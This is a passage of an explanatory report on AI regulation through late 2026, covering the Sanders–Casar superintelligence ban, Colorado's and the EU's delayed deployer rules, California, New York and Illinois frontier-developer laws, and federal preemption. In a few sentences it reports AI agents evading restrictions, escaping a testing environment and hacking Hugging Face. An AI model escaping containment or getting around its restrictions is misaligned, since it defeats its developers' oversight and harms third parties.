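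Anthropic's flotation is further evidence that investors did not expect ruinous rules for developers. On 5 November some analysts thought that month's fall might delay the flotation, but two weeks later investors bought $81 billion of the shares. Fortune reported that the share price dropped below its starting level within a week and was about 45 percent above it by 4 December. No new safety law explains a swing that large. The November fall probably did reflect fear of state and local limits on data centres, but it is weak evidence of how investors would react to rules on disclosure, testing or audits.

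### A ban that would affect almost everyone

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

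The ban may also cover models already in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and the bill's sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI." A court might read the bill more narrowly, but the objection follows from its wording.

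Read literally, "possess" could cover a business that runs such a model on its own computers, and "fund" could cover an investor who buys new shares in a developer. Chip makers would lose orders, builders would lose projects and California would lose tax revenue. The sponsors' summary includes no compensation for any of them. Developers oppose a disclosure law alone, but against this bill they would have allies in most states, including unions that usually support Democrats.

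The sponsors' case rests on the danger of losing control of AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI gained internet access on their own and worked together to get around their restrictions, and that the company took almost two weeks to notice. It also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. If the sponsors are right about the danger, the benefits of a pause could far exceed the lost income, but those benefits would be spread across everyone, including people not yet born.

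Sanders has also proposed a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the shares of the largest AI companies. If the fund kept AI shares and paid dividends to the public, it would soften the loss of jobs to AI. It would also give every American an income from AI, and so a reason to oppose a later pause.

Casar now favours a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Builders could keep building data centres and businesses could keep their current tools, so fewer people should oppose it. AI developers would still lose a lot. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period ending in October 2025, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. Casar thinks some Republicans might support the narrower ban. Democrats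 will control both houses of Congress from January, but they would still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a veto by Trump.

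## Colorado and the European Union: duties on businesses that use AI, delayed or cut back

Duties on businesses that use AI would cost each of them far less than a ban on advanced AI, but the duties have still been delayed or cut back. In 2024, Colorado and the European Union both adopted rules for AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. By early December 2026, neither set of rules had applied to any business. Colorado replaced its law about seven weeks before it was due to take effect, and the EU postponed most of its rules six days before their start date.

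### What Colorado asked of businesses

The Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people in areas such as work, housing, lending, insurance and health care. The act used the term "developers" for companies that build or sell these systems. Most of these developers make ordinary business software, such as programs that rank job applicants, and are not frontier developers.

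Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning illegal discrimination that results from using AI. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system every year and tell the attorney general if they found that it had caused such discrimination. A violation could cost up to $20,000. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they did not train the system on their own data.

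Critics objected to the law's broad scope, its burden on businesses that adopt AI and the uncertainty about how to comply, according to Byte Back (2026). The uncertainty came partly from the wording of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which defined AI as a "substantial factor" in a decision if it assisted the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". An employer whose software only sorted applications into groups could not easily tell whether the software met that definition.

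Technology companies and investors warned that the law would drive start-ups out of Colorado. Smaller firms complained that they would have to assess software they had bought but could not inspect. Hospitals, universities, school districts and local governments had the same problem. Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

They tried and failed in the spring of 2025. In August, Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session he had called mainly to close a budget gap. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who had led the push for the 2024 act, proposed a narrower version, but talks broke down over how developers and deployers should share liability when a system discriminates. The legislature instead delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026.

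### What the 2026 law dropped and kept

In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in federal court. On 27 April the court temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 1 May Rodriguez and other Democratic leaders introduced a replacement. The bill's official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that it passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May.

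The table compares the 2024 act with the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | Dropped, though older anti-discrimination laws still apply |
| Manage risk | Deployers must run a programme | Dropped |
| Assess each system's effects | Deployers, every year and after major changes | Dropped |
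| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers, within 90 days | Dropped |
| Describe high-risk systems on a public website | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Give deployers information | Uses, limits, training data and tests for discrimination | Kept, but without the tests |
| Tell people that AI will help decide | Deployers | Kept, and a prominent public notice is enough |
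| Explain a decision that goes against someone | The main reasons and AI's part in them | The decision and AI's part in it, within 30 days, with more on request |
| Let people correct their data | Deployers | Kept |
| Let people appeal to a human | Where technically feasible | Where "commercially reasonable" |

The 2024 act required employers to look for discrimination, while the new law mostly relies on individuals to notice problems. Suppose a program recommends 30 percent of the men who apply for a job and 20 percent of equally qualified women. A woman it rejects can learn that software helped make the decision and ask for a person to reconsider it, but she cannot see the gap between men and women, which an annual assessment might have revealed.

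The new law is stronger in a few places. The person who reviews an appeal must have the training and authority to overrule the software, and must not simply defer to it. Developers can no longer use contracts to make their customers pay for discrimination that the developers caused. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will also have to show customers the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account.

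Other businesses that use AI got exemptions, a form of compensation. The law exempts most decisions by hospitals and other health-care organisations, but still covers those about their own staff and about patients' financial assistance. Insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms are treated as complying with the law in their insurance business. Small firms lost their exemption, but the new law also removed the duties they had been exempt from.

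Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a business will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### What the EU asks of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to a wider range of systems than Colorado's law and places most duties on the companies that make them. Systems count as high-risk if they are used for a listed purpose, such as hiring, marking exams, scoring credit or policing. They also count as high-risk if they are safety components of products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices or lifts.

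The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, train it on suitable data, keep technical records and manage its risks throughout its life. Before selling the system, the maker must check that it meets the law's requirements. Deployers have lighter duties. An employer that uses hiring software must follow the maker's instructions, put trained people in charge of it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers and applicants about it. Public bodies and some banks and insurers must also assess how the system could affect people's rights. The fine for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

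Much of the law is deliberately vague, requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and leaving the detail to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, had asked Europe's standards organisations to finish these standards by April 2025. That spring the organisations said the work would continue into 2026.

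The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

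### The campaign to stop the clock

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The companies included Airbus, the bank BNP Paribas, the supermarket chain Carrefour and the French AI developer Mistral. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period.

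The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule that August. But in September Mario Draghi, who had written an influential report on Europe's weak economic growth, also called for a pause in the rules for high-risk AI systems. On 19 November the Commission proposed a pause in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the AI Act.

The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the national governments removed that condition and kept only the final deadlines. They had hoped to agree in April 2026, but a dispute over which products the AI Act should cover delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final law came into force on 27 July, just before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

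| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking content as AI-generated | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
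| Ban on nudification apps | None | December 2026 |

### What else the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus weakened some duties as well as postponing them. Since February 2025, every business that makes or uses AI had had to try to ensure that its staff understood it well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires businesses only to "take measures to support" that understanding, and they need not guarantee any particular level. The regulation also makes clear that AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

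The high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery makers. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. This could give the same protection with less duplication, but that depends on rules the Commission has not yet written.

Other parts of the Omnibus are stricter than the original act. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a ban from 2 December on AI that creates sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers apps made for this purpose, as well as general image generators that can easily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

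The Omnibus also gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The office now supervises most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's offices, demand access to its systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. These powers apply mainly to large technology companies.

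The Omnibus left unchanged the articles of the act that set out the duties of general-purpose model providers, but it removed the Commission's power to make the voluntary code of practice for these providers binding across the EU.

### Industry capture or repair

Critics of the delays see them as regulatory capture, in which companies get officials to serve the companies' interests, while defenders see them as a way to fix rules that were not ready. Capture can be hard to tell apart from legitimate repair because companies that want a weaker rule will point to its real faults.

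The timing in Europe mostly supports the view that the delay was a repair. The standards were late before the companies wrote their letter, and many national governments had also missed the August 2025 deadline to choose the authorities that would enforce the law. The companies asked for a two-year delay and got sixteen months for high-risk uses and twelve for products. They got no delay for general-purpose models, for which the Commission had published a code of practice in July 2025. So the EU postponed only the duties that lacked finished guidance.

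However, industry also had some influence over the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the committee writing them. This does not show that they slowed the committee down, and technical committees need people who know the technology.

The text of the Omnibus gives more support to the capture explanation. If missing standards were the only problem, the duties could have started once the standards were ready, as the Commission had proposed. Parliament and the governments instead set fixed dates, which give businesses more certainty, but they chose the latest dates that the Commission's version allowed. They also postponed deployers' duties that hardly depend on standards, such as an employer's duty to tell its workers that it uses AI to assess them.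 Missing standards also do not explain why they weakened the duty on staff training.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus for leaving too much of the AI Act in place. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because most of those demands will return when the delay ends. On this view, the EU neither gave in to industry nor fixed the law.

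The timing in Colorado does little to separate the two explanations. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the act, two years before the federal court order. A 24-page bill introduced four days after that order was probably mostly written before it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that a bipartisan committee had recommended the changes, and links the committee's creation to wider concern about overregulation, including in Washington and Brussels. Industry had complained of overregulation throughout.

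DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) stresses the end of the duty to prevent discrimination, while PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of attention from the technology to its results. The new definition seems to repair the law, because AI now has to affect the outcome of a decision, where before it only had to be capable of doing so. But the legislature could have fixed the definition and kept the duty of care. It also weakened the law by removing the most demanding parts instead of making them clearer.

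Supporters of the change can reply that the lost duties might have achieved little. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of some hiring software. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it lets employers judge whether their software is covered. But a duty can stay in force and still protect few people if few businesses act on it.

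### Why so many businesses objected

The rules on deployers in Colorado and the European Union drew complaints from a much wider range of organisations than rules on frontier developers did, although by Olson's reasoning deployers should have resisted less. Existing trade associations made this easier. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than three million businesses, could object to Colorado's rules without recruiting new members.

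Many of the objectors were also hard for politicians to ignore. Every legislator has schools, hospitals and employers in their district, but few have a frontier developer. A hospital that says it cannot afford a rule gets more sympathy than a company worth a trillion dollars. Public bodies could also object from inside government, and their compliance costs would come out of the budget legislators were trying to balance.

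Complying costs smaller businesses more per employee, because assessing a hiring program takes about the same work regardless of a business's size. If an assessment costs $20,000 a year, a firm with 5,000 employees pays $4 per employee, while a firm with 60 pays $333. Colorado's exemption stopped at 50 employees, so businesses just above that size had the most reason to complain.

Vague definitions also widened the opposition. If a law covers 1,000 businesses but leaves 5,000 unsure whether it applies to them, all 5,000 have a reason to object until someone settles the question. It is clearer who trains a frontier model, because the companies that do so know it and most other businesses can be certain that they don't.

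Deployers also depended on developers for information. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system may not know what data the developer used to train it, but under the 2024 act the bank could have faced penalties for failing to look for discrimination. Frontier developers know their own models, and most of the largest were already testing them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, although Meta refused. For the signatories, the law mostly added paperwork and the risk of fines to what they had already said they would do.

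Few people had a clear reason to defend the duties. Consumer groups and unions supported Colorado's law, but most of the job applicants it would have helped had never heard of it. Because the duties had not started, nobody had used a required assessment to prove discrimination, and few auditors yet depended on the duties for income.

The frontier developer xAI sued Colorado. One company with enough money can stop a law for a while, so wide opposition is not always the most powerful kind. The broader group of objectors helps explain why so few legislators voted to keep Colorado's law.

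### How a delay can outlast itself

Delaying the EU's high-risk rules can permanently exempt some AI systems. The rules will apply to a system already on the market when they take effect only if its maker significantly changes the design afterward. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 and stays the same could remain on sale indefinitely without meeting the rules, although it would have had to comply under the original timetable. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption matters less for AI than for most products because companies update their software often, but it also gives them a reason to avoid large changes.

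A delay also puts businesses that prepared at a disadvantage. A software company that spent 2025 documenting its hiring program for the August 2026 deadline must now compete for another sixteen months with rivals that did not do that work. It may wait to prepare for the next deadline, as some American grocers did before the EPA loosened the limits on refrigerants. If enough companies wait, they will be unready when the new date comes and can ask for another delay.

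Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Crenshaw (2026) replied for the Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this promise would not bind the state. He asked the state to wait at least a year after publishing the final rules before they took effect or, failing that, to give businesses a grace period or phase in the duties. His concern about timing was reasonable, because the final rules were due only shortly before businesses would have to follow them. Weiser's term ends in January, so his successor will decide how strictly to enforce the law.

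*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reported in late November that Colorado's law was still due to start on 1 January 2027. California's rules on automated decisions start the same day. They cover fewer systems than Colorado's because California's privacy regulator narrowed them in 2025 to software that replaces human judgement entirely or almost entirely. Large companies that operate in both states will have to prepare for California's rules whatever happens in Colorado, so another delay there would help them less.

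The EU's next test comes in 2027. The Omnibus requires the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, but sets no automatic consequence if they are late. Companies could then make the same argument for another delay, and they would again be partly right.

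## State laws for the largest AI developers: California, New York and Illinois

Laws aimed only at frontier developers have so far fared better than the duties on deployers in Colorado and the EU. The governors of California, New York and Illinois each signed such a law between September 2025 and July 2026, and no state has repealed its law. All three are milder than SB 1047, a California bill that never became law.

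### The bill Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. According to an analysis of Wiener's next bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to have strong cybersecurity, a way to shut the whole system down and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked developers' compliance, and a new state board would have updated the list of models the law covered.

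The penalties for causing harm, or an imminent risk to public safety, depended on the cost of the computing power used in training. A developer could owe up to 10 percent of that cost for a first offence and 30 percent for later ones. If it had spent $1 billion on computing, its first fine could reach $100 million.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill. Google said the bill would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", LAist reported. More than 130 start-up founders and the start-up investor Y Combinator warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Wiener replied that most small start-ups would be exempt because the bill applied only to companies that spent $100 million on training a model or $10 million on adapting one, according to Fortune (2024). But many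 start-ups build on models that larger companies release free, and some feared the bill would make those companies stop releasing them.

In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks were a matter for the federal government and that strict state rules could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, since OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing the safety rules but did not call any particular test or safeguard unreasonable. Business groups opposed the bill more strongly. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that no amendment could fix it. Anthropic, however, became more supportive after Wiener adopted several of its suggestions.

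Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought it covered too few models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. But he agreed that California should act before a catastrophe and asked a group of experts to recommend how.

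### What SB 53 dropped and kept

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It makes developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but lets them choose the methods. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that state bills on frontier AI, including New York's, shifted from liability towards transparency partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

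The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic information about their models but must still report serious incidents.

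SB 53 kept its predecessor's computing threshold, its plan for a public computing cluster and some protection for whistleblowers. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the state board. A draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. According to the committee's analysis, these changes were meant to "address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill.

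Late amendments also narrowed SB 53's protection for whistleblowers (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The law covers only employees who work on the risk of serious incidents, so it does not protect an outside expert whom a developer hires to test a model.

Developers objected to this bill much less than to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it and wrote that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards. OpenAI, Google and Meta are not on the committee's list of opponents, but trade associations that represent some of them called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to fix violations.

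The associations also complained that the law's main duties did not apply to smaller developers, which might build equally dangerous models. Newsom's experts had similarly cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. But extending the duties to small firms would have given the bill many more opponents.

### New York's rewrite and Illinois's audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December, after legislators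 agreed to rewrite it.

The amended RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in March 2026, is much closer to California's law. It drops the ban on risky releases, and Mondaq reports that Hochul planned to reduce the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The two states now require identical frameworks and reports on new models, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The smaller fines are technically a reversal, since New York had already adopted the law, but Hochul made them a condition of signing it. They are therefore better evidence of what it took to pass the law than of how long it will last.

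New York's law is stricter than California's in two ways. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That office could tighten the law without a new vote in the legislature, whereas California's technology department can only recommend changes.

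Illinois went further with SB 315, which its House passed unanimously in May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). The bill requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that auditors will check whether a company has met its own standards. A company that promises "appropriate testing" will pass more easily than one that promises 500 hours of testing by outside experts, so the audits could encourage vaguer promises.

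The table compares the duties of large developers in the three states. The California entries come from the committee's analysis, and the New York and Illinois entries come from summaries by law firms, including Davis Polk and Latham & Watkins.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties a year later |
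| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
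| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Attorney general |

A developer would gain little from repeal in one state, because the other two have similar laws and would still require it to write a framework. Few developers could afford to leave all three states, which legislators estimate make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate.

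### What a $1 million fine means to a large developer

The full duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of that amount, which a company at the threshold takes in every 17.5 hours. Anthropic's revenue is far larger, at $17 billion a quarter. The next table shows how long a developer of Anthropic's size would take to bring in enough revenue to cover the maximum fine for a first violation under different rules.

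| Rule | Maximum first fine | Time to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as it takes effect | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act as first passed | $10 million | 1.3 hours |
| SB 1047, if training used $1 billion of computing | $100 million | 13 hours |
| EU AI Act, at 3 percent of yearly turnover | About $2 billion | 11 days |

Fines this small give developers almost no reason to seek repeal. If a company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine each year, repeal would save it an average of $100,000 a year in fines, less than a good lobbyist costs. Disclosure might cost more, at $10 million a year in staff time, but companies that already write safety frameworks would spend much of that anyway. AI donors still campaigned against one of the RAISE Act's sponsors, which suggests that they were more worried about stricter future laws.

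Small fines also give developers little reason to obey. Suppose a developer's framework requires a test that would delay a launch and cost the developer 1 percent of a quarter's revenue. A company of Anthropic's size would save $170 million in sales by skipping the test. California would have to prove 170 separate violations, at $1 million each, for its fines to equal that amount.

The laws can still influence companies because journalists, customers and rivals can check whether a company follows its published framework. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A legal duty makes it harder to do that quietly, though a Californian developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

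### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", because the law lets developers choose their own safety plans. The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

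In a more serious incident that July, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Under the law, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The late amendments to SB 53 had limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. KQED reports that OpenAI told law enforcement about the hack, but SB 53 apparently did not require it to tell the state.

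Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The bill might have covered the hack, because it would have required developers to report certain uncontrolled behaviour that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. It is much harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the hack.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Bonta's two main claims rest on older laws. In one, he accuses OpenAI of deceptive business practices, and in the other, he treats the risk to the internet as a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single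 out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the state's arguments "novel" and "untested".

The older law on business practices could cost OpenAI more than SB 53 would. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could bring a penalty of $1 million, the maximum SB 53 allows for a single violation. Courts have some freedom in how they count violations, and a company with millions of users could face a large total.

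Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom proposed a much stronger law. It would give the state power to shut down AI systems in an emergency, set minimum safety standards, require outside oversight and limit how far AI can improve itself. His term ends in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide what happens to it. That month the state must publish its first summary of reported incidents and advise legislators on whether to change which developers the existing law covers.

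The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later rules while AI is changing quickly. California seems to be moving towards stricter rules, but SB 53 did not require anyone to report the hack that did most to expose the need for them.

### Why the laws have lasted so far

One explanation is that the laws exempt small firms from most duties, which leaves few companies with a reason to fight them. SB 1047 also exempted most start-ups, and their founders still fought it, but the newer exemption may work better because it is clearer. Under SB 1047, a start-up that adapted someone else's model had to consider how much it might later spend on adapting it. A company with $20 million in revenue knows that SB 53's main duties do not apply to it.

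The low cost of compliance seems to explain more. In both California and New York, lawmakers removed the provisions that could have cost large developers the most, including the largest fines and the bans on risky releases, before the final version took effect. The remaining requirements were close to what the leading developers said they already did. Carmakers and coal companies seldom faced pollution rules that close to their existing practices.

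Illinois is a partial exception, because no state had required audits before. But if an audit costs $5 million a year, that is less than 0.01 percent of the revenue of a developer of Anthropic's size. This suggests that developers can tolerate a new duty if it is cheap enough. The audits have not started, so nobody knows what they will cost or how companies will react if an auditor finds a serious failure.

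The laws also have support beyond the Democrats who run the three states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees signs of a consensus on safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. All three laws let developers meet some state duties by following equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). This weakens the complaint that states create conflicting rules, though Congress could still override the laws.

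The record so far is short. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, less than half as long as Australia's carbon price was, and the other two laws do not apply yet.

### Whether large developers gain from them

Some critics suspect that the largest developers accept these laws because the laws benefit them. As with Colorado's assessments, a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller rival's revenue. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 percent of revenue from a developer with $500 million in revenue, but only about 0.015 percent of Anthropic's. The cost could matter to a developer that has just crossed the threshold. It does not keep new companies out, because they are exempt from the costly duties until they grow large.

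Developers may gain more from the laws' leniency. Rules that let a company write its own standards give it a form of official approval and can make stricter rules seem less urgent. SB 53 also stops California cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites research arguing that technical claims about safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

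The political scientist Daniel Carpenter warns that a rule is not captured just because it suits one group. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is therefore weak evidence of capture, since a company can want a rule that also serves the public. The late amendments are better evidence of industry influence. Legislators removed the audits after companies had objected to the bill, even though Newsom's experts had stressed the value of independent evaluation. But the legislators may also have been trying to avoid another veto.

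A new California bill, the Assure Act, would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The response to it should be a better test of why developers supported SB 53. Those that wanted effective oversight should be willing to accept much of the bill, while those that supported SB 53 because it required little of them will have a reason to fight it.

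## The fight to override state AI laws, and the money spent on the 2026 elections

Congress can override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all at once, so a company that dislikes them does not need to persuade each legislature to repeal its own. President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have tried to secure such an override several times since 2025, so far without success. Investors and executives who want a single set of national rules also spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 congressional elections. Groups that want stricter rules spent heavily against them, with help from Anthropic.

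### Attempts at preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The first attempts to preempt state AI laws included no federal rules in exchange, but later attempts included more and more.

| Date | Attempt | Effect on state laws | New federal duties for developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Budget bill | No enforcement for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
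| December 2025 | Defence bill | A similar ban | None | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits, and loss of some broadband money | None | In force, but cannot override a law by itself |
| June 2026 | House draft | Override of laws on developing AI, for three years | Safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day | Not law |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override, with details still under negotiation | A duty of care, and a federal power to block releases | Not law |

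The ten-year ban on state AI laws was part of the budget bill that cut the clean-energy credits. Its supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors.

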